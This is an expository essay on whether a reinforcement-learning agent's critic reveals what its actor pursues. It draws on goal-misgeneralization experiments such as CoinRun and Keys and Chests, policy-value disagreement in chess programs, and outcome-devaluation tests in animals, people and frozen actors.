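Suppose a rat-like agent has several rounds remaining at the two levers, and its actor has two features. The first is 1 when the better lever is on the left, and the second is the number of rounds remaining. The policy head's weights are (2, 1) for left and (0, 1) for right, and a probe decodes value with the weights (0, 0.5). When the better lever is on the left, the preference for left is 2 higher than the preference for right, so the agent chooses left 88 per cent of the time. Adding a round raises the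 decoded value by 0.5, but it raises both preferences by 1, so the probability of choosing left stays the same. The probe can decode value perfectly from this actor, even though the value has no effect on the choice.

If researchers change an earlier layer's features along the direction that encodes value, later layers transform the change, so researchers have to run the altered network and record the new action probabilities. A difference in behaviour would not be enough to show that value information caused it, because any large or unusual change to the features can disrupt a policy, and the value direction may overlap with the directions for difficulty, elapsed time or the position of a lever. Researchers would have to compare the effect with the effects of equally large changes in random directions and in the directions that encode these other quantities.

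The intervention would also have to change behavior in the way that changing a value would. If the agent chooses by comparing actions, raising the value of the current state should make no difference, so the intervention has to target the value of what one action leads to. For the agent choosing between two doors, raising the value that the network encodes for the left-hand box should make it more likely to choose the left door, and lowering that value should make it less likely to. Larger changes should have larger effects, and the agent should still open doors and press levers competently.

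Researchers could also erase all the value information that a probe can read. If the action probabilities stayed the same, the actor was not using value in that form, though it might still use value encoded in a way the probe could not detect. If performance fell, the actor was using something in the erased features, but researchers would need the same tests to show that it was value and not difficulty.

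## Does the discarded critic show what the policy pursues?

A developer who wants to know what a frozen actor pursues could probe its features for value information, but it is simpler to keep the critic, which training has already produced and which outputs value directly. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) notes that people who train PPO critics usually don't save or release them. The paper proposes using the critic to steer a language model's choice of words. A developer could also use it to infer what the policy pursues, but only if the critic and the policy agree. Their agreement matters most in unfamiliar situations, where the developer most needs a prediction.

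### What ties the two together

In PPO, the actor and the critic learn from the same experience but have different training targets, which *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) writes out. Training adjusts the actor to increase the clipped advantage objective. It adjusts the critic to reduce a squared error,

(V(s) − target)²

where the target combines rewards the agent received with the critic's own later predictions. Neither formula penalises disagreement between the two networks.

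Even a perfect critic would not fully reveal the actor's choices. In Hayden and Niv's juice example, V is 3 whether the actor always takes the third action or always takes the fourth. To rank actions using V, a developer has to simulate each one and compare the resulting values of r + γV(s').

The critic's influence on the actor is also limited, and depends on λ, the PPO parameter that sets how much the advantages rely on the critic. When λ = 1, the advantage is the reward the agent went on to collect minus V(s), so V(s) is only a baseline and its errors cancel on average. When λ is lower, the critic's errors reach the actor, but only through actions the agent took in states it visited. Outside the training data, the two networks need not generalise in the same way.

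### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration of an actor and its critic learning different goals. It used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Its actor and critic shared most of one network.

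They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to use them for a goal other than the one rewarded in training. Going to the coin and going to the end had always earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward to tell them apart.

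To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its average output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although the maps did not rule out some role for the coin. From this evidence, a developer would have correctly predicted that the agent would head for the end of the level and ignore the coin.

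In the next test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. Neither staying there nor going on earned a reward, so with γ = 0.999 the critic's estimates imply that staying is worth 0.999 × V(at the wall) and going on is worth the lower value of 0.999 × V(beyond the wall). An agent that followed the critic would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The actor went through the wall every one of the 114 times it reached it.

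Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. They attribute the difference to inductive biases, a network's tendencies to generalise in one way rather than another. Both results were consistent with the training data. Near the end of a level, moving right led to the coin, so it tended to have a positive advantage. Reaching the coin ended the episode, so the agent never got to the far side of the wall and was never corrected for going too far. The critic had learned that reward was close whenever the wall was close.

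The critic substantially influenced this actor. Langosco and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so a reward 20 steps ahead entered the advantage directly at only 36 per cent of its usual weight, and the rest had to come through the critic's predictions. The actor and critic still disagreed, despite this influence and their shared layers.

"Move right" and "move to the wall" are only descriptions that fit the results, and Langosco and colleagues say that other goals could explain the agent's behaviour. The critic's value estimate may also peak where it does only because the agent used to receive reward there. Even so, a developer who used the peak to predict where the agent would stop would have been wrong every time.

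### Have later studies found the same split?

Several groups have reproduced the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, found that an agent trained in the default setting typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find them anywhere in it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a policy that only moved or jumped to the right. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it.

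In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let PPO agents in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help. When the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied mazes and scored each policy on a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese used to be. Both studies examine what agents do and how to improve it, so the comparison of actor and critic at the permeable wall still appears to rest on the 2022 experiment alone.

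A newer study found a similar split in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, though it is not a PPO agent. Its single network has a policy head, which learns to match the moves that a search examines most, and a value head, which learns to predict the result of the game. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the network favoured the winning move but the final policy did not. In 97.0 per cent of them, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's choice. In one puzzle, the policy gave a quiet king move a probability of 53 per cent and a winning rook sacrifice 32 per cent. The value head put the chance of winning at 0.9 per cent after the king move and 99.5 per cent after the sacrifice.

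Sandmann and colleagues chose these puzzles because the policy got them wrong, so the 97 per cent does not measure how often the heads disagree in ordinary play. The policy solved 88.6 per cent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The 97 per cent result still fits the idea that agreement depends on what training covered. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the failed puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. Training would therefore have pushed the policy towards the value head's choice if these positions had come up, which they most likely never did.

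A developer who has both networks can measure such disagreement. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) compares AlphaZero's policy π_p with a policy π_v based on its value estimates:

D = Σ_a π_p(a|s) log(π_p(a|s)/π_v(a|s))

D is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge. The paper found disagreement even in small games such as noughts and crosses and Connect Four. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) also reports that AlphaZero's value estimates generalise poorly to positions it rarely or never visited in training. In such positions, a large D could reflect a bad value estimate as easily as an odd policy.

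### Critics that cannot rank actions

PPO critics can also be poor guides when the environment stays the same. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained PPO to act as a broker in a simulated market where the best trading rate can be calculated. In each of 120 test states, they compared trading 10 units faster than the policy's choice with trading 10 units slower. They ranked the two actions first by adding the immediate reward to the critic's value for the next state, and then by simulating the rest of the episode 32 times. The rankings agreed in 51.7 per cent of cases, which is about chance level, and in 49.3 per cent when cases with no clear winner in the simulations were left out. Yet the same critics could distinguish states with high expected returns from states with low ones.

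Squared error helps explain this combination. If returns vary between −10 and 10, a critic that is wrong by 0.1 has a very small training error. But if two actions lead to states that differ in value by 0.01, an error of that size can easily make the critic rank the actions in the wrong order.

Critics for language models have the same weakness. *VinePPO* (2024) sampled five possible next steps in a piece of reasoning and checked whether PPO's critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance. *Hista and Numca* (2026) found that the critic's estimates tend to collapse to the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. Such a critic can help predict how well the model will do on a problem, but it is little help in identifying which steps the model favours. These three studies compare critics with actual returns, not with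 the actor's preferences. They still count against inferring a PPO policy's goals from V, because that inference depends on small differences in value that the critic often gets wrong.

### Actors that learn directly from Q

SAC should bind the actor and critic more closely than PPO does. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, PPO uses its critic only to reduce the noise in the actor's updates, whereas SAC trains its actor to maximise the critic's Q. For states drawn from stored experience, SAC adjusts the actor to increase

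E[Q(s, a) − τ log π(a|s)]

where the average is over the actions the actor would choose now. This objective contains no reward, so whatever the actor learns about reward has to come through Q. If the action is a drug dose, the update uses the slope of Q to find out whether a slightly higher or lower dose would have a higher value, and moves the actor's dose in that direction. The agent need not have tried the new dose.

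Suppose the left-hand lever is worth 1 and the right-hand lever 0.5, but a SAC critic wrongly values the right-hand lever at 1.5. With τ = 0.25, the actor's preference gap moves towards (1 − 1.5)/0.25 = −2, at which it would choose the worse lever 88 per cent of the time until new experience corrected the critic. An equally large error in a PPO critic's V would not have this effect, because the PPO actor learns from the rewards it collects at the levers. A SAC critic is therefore a better record of its actor's preferences, including the mistaken ones, and it ranks actions without simulating them.

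Developers of language models don't yet have this option. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports that nobody has trained a language model in the SAC style. Passing the training signal back through a large critic takes too much compute, and existing versions of SAC for discrete actions don't scale to vocabularies of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens.

In *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, Dimitrov and Spigler (2026) describe a SAC agent whose actor and critic did agree. The agent chooses drug doses between 0 and 1 for a simulated tumour that contains drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells. They count the tumour as cured if it stays below 5 per cent of its maximum size for 200 consecutive days, with resistant cells in the minority. They also wrote a teacher program that gives no drug until competition from the sensitive cells has reduced the resistant ones, then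 gives the full dose as far as toxicity allows, and finally holds the dose at 0.25. A network trained to imitate the teacher cured the tumour in all 30 tests.

Dimitrov and Spigler then continued training this network with SAC. Within 1,000 updates, its cure rate fell from 100 per cent to zero at all five strengths of entropy reward they tried. The collapsed policy gave a low dose from the start and kept the tumour at a stable size without curing it.

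To see whether the critic valued the collapsed policy's doses above the teacher's, they compared its Q for the dose the teacher gave with its Q for the dose the collapsed policy would have given, in each state of the teacher's successful course of treatment. The collapsed policy's dose had the higher Q in 96 per cent of states, and the average across ten random starting conditions was 94.8 per cent. The difference in Q averaged 0.35 while the teacher was waiting and 1.83 while it was holding the maintenance dose. A developer who had examined this critic's Q-values would have correctly predicted that the actor would depart from the teacher's course.

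SAC's training rule should produce this agreement, but the main figure comes from a single collapsed agent. Dimitrov and Spigler consider the critic's ranking an error that may have caused the collapse, though they acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove it. TD3, which also trains its actor on Q but has no entropy reward, collapsed in the same way, which fits their explanation.

However, the critic's ranking may be correct. Q assumes that the agent returns to its current policy after the action, so after the collapse the critic had to value one dose from the teacher followed by the collapsed policy's treatment. That could be worth less than following the collapsed policy throughout, even if the teacher's full course would earn far more reward than either. The ranking therefore shows which dose the policy favours next, but not how it values a cure.

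This study also doesn't show that a SAC agent would have stopped at CoinRun's wall. Dimitrov and Spigler tested the critic in the same simulated tumour, whereas Langosco and colleagues changed the environment after training. No training episode had gone past the wall, so SAC's actor and critic would both be extrapolating there too.

### Are the critic's values preferences?

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, disagree about how much a critic reveals about what an agent pursues. One proposal is to treat the critic's values as the agent's preferences. It starts from the idea that human preferences may largely come from a brain system that works like a critic and can value even abstract ideas such as freedom. If an AI system were built similarly, developers could read its values in one place and perhaps edit them. For example, they could prompt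 the system to represent human flourishing and then raise the value the critic assigns to it.

Heroin is a counterexample. It would strongly excite most people's reward systems, but it would be odd to say that people who avoid it prefer it. On this view, the actor has learned over a lifetime to avoid heroin, and a person's reward circuitry alone would not reveal that. Defenders of the proposal reply that people avoid heroin because they foresee addiction, and that their critic gives that future a very low value. The critic would then still govern choices people make by thinking ahead, though perhaps not their habits.

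This reply works only if the agent consults its critic before it acts, as AlphaZero does. A frozen PPO actor acts without one, so its behavior is closer to the habits that the proposal already treats as a possible exception.

Ben Amitay raised a more general objection in a forum discussion of an AI architecture proposed by Yann LeCun. He wrote that the actor's values need not be the same as the critic's output. He expects both parts to develop their own specialised models of the world and some ability to plan, and he recommends looking at the architecture and training method instead of relying on the labels. Amitay offered no experiment, but the CoinRun result is an example of what he describes. His advice also applies to PPO and SAC, whose critics have the same name but affect their actors very differently.

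The proposal to edit a system's values has the same problem. If a developer edited the saved CoinRun critic to give coins a high value, the frozen actor would still run past them. The edit could affect the agent's behaviour only if training resumed.

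## What does insensitivity to devaluation reveal?

Editing the saved critic or the reward does not change a frozen actor's behaviour, so the actor will usually fail the outcome devaluation test that psychologists use to identify habits in rats. This failure is much weaker evidence of habit than a rat's failure would be, because the simplest version of the test gives the actor no way to pass.

### The test at the two levers

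The entropy-regularised agent from the lever example chooses left, for a pellet worth 1, over right, for sucrose worth 0.5, on 88 per cent of trials. If the pellet becomes worthless, the difference in value changes from 0.5 to −0.5. With τ = 0.25, an agent that re-evaluated its options would then have a gap of −0.5/0.25 = −2 and choose left on 12 per cent of trials. The frozen actor keeps its gap of 2 and still chooses left on 88 per cent. It would earn an average of 0.06 per trial, compared with 0.44 for the agent that re-evaluated.

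The table shows the percentage chance of choosing left for four agents that behave identically before the change and do not learn during the test. The stored-Q agent applies the softmax rule to the values 1 and 0.5. The repetition habit has copied a long run of choices, 88 per cent of them left, and its habit strengths are scaled to give the same odds as the stored-Q agent. The planner has a model of what each lever delivers and looks up what that outcome is worth now. An agent counts as informed if its record of what each outcome is worth, if it has one, is updated to reflect the change.

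| Agent | What it consults | Before the change | Pellet worthless, agent not informed | Pellet worthless, agent informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-Q agent | Values of 1 and 0.5 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Frozen actor | A preference gap of 2 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Repetition habit | Habit strengths of 0.88 and 0.12 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Planner | What each lever delivers and what that is worth | 88% | 88% | 12% |

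The first three agents have no record of outcomes to update, so they behave alike throughout, and telling them apart takes a different kind of experiment. The planner also stays at 88 per cent if it receives no information about the change. An agent that keeps choosing left could therefore be any of the four, unless the experimenter knows that it received this information. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the source of control is hard to infer from people's behaviour too.

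### Why a frozen actor is bound to fail

When experimenters make a rat ill after it eats a pellet, the rat experiences both the taste and the illness, so it can connect them. An artificial agent's reward function is part of the training program, so changing the pellet's reward from 1 to 0 alters a number that the deployed actor does not receive as an input.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that a language model's reply depends only on its weights, its context (the text it has been given) and a random draw, unless an experimenter intervenes inside the model. The same is true of the lever actor, with its observation in place of the context. We therefore know without running the experiment that its action probabilities stay the same if its weights and observation do.

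The frozen actor's gap would also remain at 2 however many of the worthless pellets it received. If the lever agent were still learning, with the update from the earlier example, its gap would fall from 2 to 1, then 0.25, then −0.31, so it would favour the right lever after three updates.

Long training tends to make rats insensitive to devaluation, but a frozen actor is insensitive after any amount of training. If engineers had stopped the lever agent after a single update, with a gap of 0.5, it would have chosen left 62 per cent of the time both before and after the change.

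### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to give the agent a signal that it can perceive and has learned to interpret. Painting the pellets red would change the actor's observation, but an actor that had never seen red pellets could respond in almost any way. The experimenter could instead train the agent on a separate task in which it accepts or refuses foods directly and a red light marks those that earn nothing. Once the agent refuses marked foods, the experimenter can turn on the light for pellets and return the agent to the levers.

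The experimenter must also check that the signal registered, for example by offering the agent pellets directly before the lever test. If the agent refuses the pellets but keeps pressing the left lever, the devaluation worked and the pressing is insensitive to it. If the agent takes the pellets, the devaluation failed, and the experimenter can't infer anything about habit from continued pressing.

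The change must also be large enough to make the old behaviour a mistake. If the pellet's value fell from 1 to 0.6, the left lever would still be the better one. An agent that re-evaluated would choose it 60 per cent of the time, and one that always took the best action would not change its behaviour.

Any shift in behaviour also needs a comparison, because an unusual input can disrupt a policy without conveying anything about value. Schulz and Scheuber note that researchers can copy a trained machine exactly, so they can compare it with a copy that did not go through the same history. At the levers, one copy could get the red light for pellets while the other got it for a food that neither lever delivers. If only the first copy moved away from the left lever, the light alone would not explain the shift.

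### When devaluation fails in people

Studies of people show that experimenters can easily mistake a failed devaluation for a habit. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had trained for three days kept working for a food after just eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day cut back. Later studies did not reproduce the difference. Two of the groups found that most of their participants hardly cut back after either amount of training, and suggested that the task creates habits within a day.

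Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these participants still wanted the food, since they did not have to eat what they earned during the test and could keep it for later. The researchers therefore used money instead. They had 107 students press keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount. About half trained for one day and the rest for three. The researchers then told the students that one of the two outcomes would now reduce their earnings, asked how pleasant each seemed, and ran a test without rewards.

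The amount of training did not significantly affect how far the students cut back. A statistical grouping classed 71 of them as sensitive and 36 as less sensitive. Of those 36, 24 had trained for one day and 12 for three, the opposite of what habit formation would predict. The less sensitive students also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did. Across all the students, those who rated the two outcomes further apart changed their behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two earlier groups and found similar correlations, 0.20 and 0.28, between changes in how much people liked the food and changes in their pressing.

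These correlations are modest, so failed devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence. The grouping method also caused some of it. A few students never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test, but the method classed them as insensitive because they had pressed very little beforehand, which made their change small. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend checking the devaluation for each person, since a large average drop in ratings can hide people for whom the devaluation failed.

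The same problem affects contingency degradation, which changes the link between action and reward. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 participants. The participants practised one response about four times as much as another over three days. During training, a press earned coins with probability 0.6 and doing nothing earned none. In the test, a press still earned coins with probability 0.6, but doing nothing earned them with probability 0.9.

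Extra practice did not make people more persistent. In the first experiment, the response rate fell from 0.90 to 0.38 for the heavily practised response and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. The people who kept pressing tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing produced the coins. Molinero and colleagues argue that this persistence is goal-directed, because these people were doing what they thought would earn the most. Like the uninformed planner in the table, they were acting on an outdated belief.

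Molinero and colleagues made pressing worse than doing nothing because some earlier studies had only weakened the link between pressing and reward. When pressing has no downside and still raises the chance of a reward, it remains the best choice, so a person who keeps pressing may be planning well.

People may also disregard a devaluation that has no immediate consequences for them. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes two experiments in which people worked for lemonades while seeing symbols they had learned to associate with each drink. At first, a drink's symbol made people work harder for that drink. The experimenters then gave one drink a bad taste. When participants had to drink their earnings after each block, the symbol for the spoiled drink no longer had this effect. When they could take the drinks away in bottles,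 the effect disappeared in the first block but returned in the second. Eder and Dignath conclude that insensitivity to outcomes is not built into habits but depends on the system that controls them. A frozen actor has no such system unless engineers add one.

### Passing the test without planning

A frozen actor can also pass a devaluation test without planning, because it could have learned to respond to hunger before it was frozen. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that an agent stops pursuing food when it is full because it evaluates the predicted consequences.

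Suppose engineers give the lever actor an extra input m, which is 1 when the agent is hungry and 0 when it is full. During training, pellets are worth m and sucrose is always worth 0.5. At the entropy-regularised optimum, the preference gap is

(m − 0.5)/0.25 = 4m − 2

The gap is 2 when the agent is hungry and −2 when it is full. If the engineers freeze this actor and then set m to 0, it immediately chooses left only 12 per cent of the time, even in an extinction test. It behaves exactly like the informed planner, but the actor has no model of what the levers deliver and does not search through consequences. Training gave it two sets of preferences, and the hunger input selects between them.

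The difference would appear if the pellets lost value in a way that training had not covered. If they became poisonous while the agent was still hungry, m would remain 1 and the actor would still choose left 88 per cent of the time. A planner that learned about the poison would switch. Dickinson's group found that a rat's response to a loss of hunger also depends on its experience.

Engineers often use a similar arrangement, giving the actor a description of the current goal as an input so that one policy can serve many purposes. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) describes an actor-critic method that samples goals from the environment during training and uses a learned model of the environment to compute rewards. The policy does not need that model to choose an action. A goal-conditioned policy can change its behavior immediately when a user replaces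 "fetch the pellet" with "fetch the sucrose", provided its training covered both goals.

An actor with memory can adapt in another way. A recurrent network's internal state carries information from one step to the next and keeps changing after the weights are frozen. In their 2018 work on meta-reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues trained such networks on many related tasks, with their previous action and reward as inputs. The trained networks could then adapt to a new task with fixed weights. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* describes the idea as one learning algorithm giving rise to another, more efficient one.

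A recurrent actor of this kind could train on the levers in many boxes, with the better reward on the left in some and on the right in others. If the left lever then began to deliver worthless pellets, the actor would receive a reward of 0 as an input, its internal state would change, and it would soon favour the right lever. But it can adapt this way only if it receives outcomes. In an extinction test, neither lever delivers anything, so the actor gets the same inputs whether or not the pellets have lost their value. Its choices may change, but an identical copy whose pellets had kept their value would change its choices in the same way. The actor would therefore fail the test, which a goal-directed rat passes.

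Animals may also adapt through changes in an internal state. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports that animals used the locations of past rewards to infer which option was currently likely to be rewarded, and that dopamine did not cause these changes in belief. The paper tests a possible explanation in a model where a recurrent network infers the hidden state by predicting observations, and a reinforcement learner learns which action to take in each state.

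A language model with frozen weights can still adapt through its context. If a user writes that pellets are now worthless, the model may stop choosing them, but the change will disappear in a new conversation without that message. This doesn't show that the model weighed the consequences, because its training text contains many descriptions of people who stop working for worthless things, and it may be continuing that pattern. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this kind of extrapolation from training text.

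### Signals the actor has learned to ignore

An actor may receive the relevant signal but have learned to ignore it. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes one cause, called policy confounding. As an agent settles on a policy, it keeps visiting the same situations, and features of those situations become linked to reward only because of the route the agent takes. The network may then rely on these features and ignore information it would need on a different route.

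The main example is a maze with two goals at the far end, one green and one purple. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that shows which goal will give a reward of 1. The other goal gives a reward of -1. The agent can remember what it has seen, but a trained agent hardly needs to, because it takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From its first step onwards, its position shows which signal it saw.

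Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in this maze and then put ice in the middle, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal. Their performance on the icy maze improved early in training, along with performance on the ordinary one, but declined once they had committed to their preferred routes.

Under the same conditions, DQN performed well in both mazes. It learned from a store of 100,000 past experiences, many of them from earlier, more random policies. When Suau and colleagues reduced the store to 10,000, DQN's performance on the icy maze fell too. Both versions of DQN consulted stored values, so the narrow range of experience caused the rigidity, not the kind of quantity stored. For PPO, replacing 20 per cent of actions with random ones during training prevented the decline in this maze, although random noise was not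 enough in another. All the environments were small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how much policy confounding occurs in more realistic settings.

Policy confounding could make the result of a devaluation test depend on its timing. For example, an agent might have a light that shows whether it needs food or water, and take the upper corridor to food and the lower one to water. After its first turn, it can infer which it needs from its position. If the light changes from food to water before the agent sets off, it takes the lower corridor, but if the change comes when it is halfway along the upper corridor, it may carry on to the food even though it can still see the light. An experimenter who ran only the second test might conclude that the agent was insensitive to the value of food, when it had only stopped using the light at that point on its route.

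### Why did an agent gather useless keys?

An agent that keeps pursuing something after it has lost its use may not value the thing for itself. Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun agent ran past the coin, found a possible case of such pursuit in another game, Keys and Chests. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. Each key can open only one chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test.

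With three keys and six chests, every key can open a chest, but with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It also sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already owned, which were displayed in the corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

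Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this objective was easier to learn because keys were less sparse than the reward. On this reading, keys began as a means to a reward, and the agent came to pursue them for their own sake. The critic probably did assign more value to situations where the agent held a key, since a chest usually followed. But the deployed agent has no critic, so any value that keys still had for it would have to be in the actor.

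A simpler explanation is that the agent had learned to approach keys and kept doing so. Throughout training, moving towards a key tended to have a positive advantage, so the updates made that movement more likely whenever a key was in view. Nothing in the test reversed those updates. This explanation also fits the agent's attempts to reach the displayed keys, which seem to be a response to how a key looks. Chests were plentiful in training and the agent could use its keys quickly, so it probably had little experience of a display full of unused keys.

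Alternatively, the agent may have been pursuing chests without registering that there were now too few of them. A planner that assumed every key opens a chest would expect six keys to open six chests, so it would collect every key even if it cared only about chests. Its mistake would resemble that of Molinero and colleagues' participants who kept pressing because they thought pressing still worked. In training, the agent never had more keys than it could use, so it had little reason to compare the number of keys with the number of chests.

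The experiment does not settle which reading is right. The change was visible on the screen, so the agent had a better chance of responding to it than to a hidden change in reward, but Langosco and colleagues did not check whether the network registered the surplus of keys. Gathering extra keys also reduced the agent's discounted return only slightly, since with their discount factor of 0.999, a 20-step detour lowers the value of the next chest by only about 2 per cent. For now, the best explanation seems to be that a trained response persisted, because this requires no separate value for keys and no model of what they are for, and it accounts most directly for the agent's attempts to reach keys it already had.

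### Does skilled pursuit require a stored value?

The agent's skill is the main objection to calling its behaviour a response. An agent that had memorised "up, up, right" would get stuck in a new maze, but these agents find their way through mazes they have never seen. In another test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, both placed at random. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which it could not have done by repeating a fixed series of moves.

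However, the actor could have done this with a general rule that turns the layout of a maze into the next move. Training on many different mazes favours such a rule, which does not need to include the target's value. If the reward for reaching the line had been 10 instead of 1, the shortest route would have been the same. Skilled pursuit therefore shows that the actor's mapping from observations to actions generalises well, but not that the actor uses a stored value.

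A formal test of goal-directedness by Langosco and colleagues illustrates the difference. It compares how probable a path is for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it is for a "device", which follows a fixed rule. They tried it on paths in a grid world, including some that led to where the goal used to be, and it gave these a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. But a program had generated the paths by taking the shortest route to a chosen square, without learning any values. The devices were also very limited, since they could react only to the type of square in front of them. An actor that sees the whole maze can follow a much more capable rule.

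Agents that rank many targets consistently provide stronger evidence for something like values. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in randomly generated mazes. Each agent trained with one target, or with one target and then another. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

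They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. The agents were thus fairly consistent, although training had never rewarded them for ranking objects.

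The agents may not have stored these scores as values. Only the differences between the scores matter, so, like an actor's preferences, they leave out the level of value. Each agent had received reward from at most two of the 24 objects, and half of the objects had a colour or shape that never appeared in these agents' training. Most of the scores therefore cannot be records of reward from the objects themselves. They seem to reflect resemblance to a past target, with shape usually counting for more than colour. A stored value that spread to similar objects could produce this result, but so could a learned tendency to approach certain features.

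Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted. After three million steps of training with a new target, agents were still drawn to features of the old one, even when the two targets had nothing in common. Although this resembles insensitivity to devaluation, the old target was never devalued in a way the agents could detect. In these experiments, the mazes in the second stage contained only the new target, so the agents never reached the old one and found that it no longer earned a reward.

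## Which experiments could tell the accounts apart?

Letting an agent reach a worthless outcome and learn from it reveals much more about what the agent has stored than a standard devaluation test does.

### Resume learning and watch one press

The actor in the two-lever example has a preference gap of 2 and an 88 per cent chance of choosing left. Suppose the pellet on the left becomes worthless, the sucrose on the right is still worth 0.5, and engineers switch learning back on. They leave out the entropy bonus because it would shrink the gap whatever the critic did. The actor then presses left and gets no reward.

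The trial ends there, so the prediction error is 0 − V. A saved critic still outputs 0.94, the average reward before the change, so the error is −0.94. With a step size of 1, the preference for left falls by 0.94 × 0.12 = 0.11 and the preference for right rises by the same amount. With a blank critic held at 0, the error is 0 and the actor doesn't change. A repetition habit grows slightly stronger, because repetition strengthens any action the agent takes. A stored Q of 1 for the left lever falls.

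One press of the right lever, which still earns 0.5, is just as informative. With the saved critic, the error is 0.5 − 0.94 = −0.44, so the actor becomes less likely to press right, even though right is now the better lever. With the blank critic, the error is 0.5, so the actor becomes more likely to press right. The table gives the chance of choosing left after each press, starting from 88 per cent, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the repetition habit and the stored Q.

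| Learner | After one unrewarded left press | After one rewarded right press |
|---|---|---|
| Actor with the saved critic | 86% | 94% |
| Actor with a blank critic held at 0 | 88% | 75% |
| Repetition habit | 89% | 82% |
| Stored-Q agent | 83% | 88% |

Each learner has its own pattern across the two columns, but the saved and blank critics can be told apart only by looking at individual presses, because their average effects are the same. With the saved critic, each left press (88 per cent of presses) lowers the preference for left by 0.11 and each right press (12 per cent) raises it by 0.39, so the average change is about −0.05. With the blank critic, left presses change nothing and each right press lowers the preference for left by 0.44, which also averages about −0.05. The averages match because the two critics serve only as baselines, and a baseline doesn't affect the average update.

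This proposed experiment would be easy to run on an artificial agent, because engineers can make many copies and give each a single press. In a rat, the effect of one press would probably be impossible to distinguish from ordinary variation in behaviour, and nobody can give a rat a blank critic.

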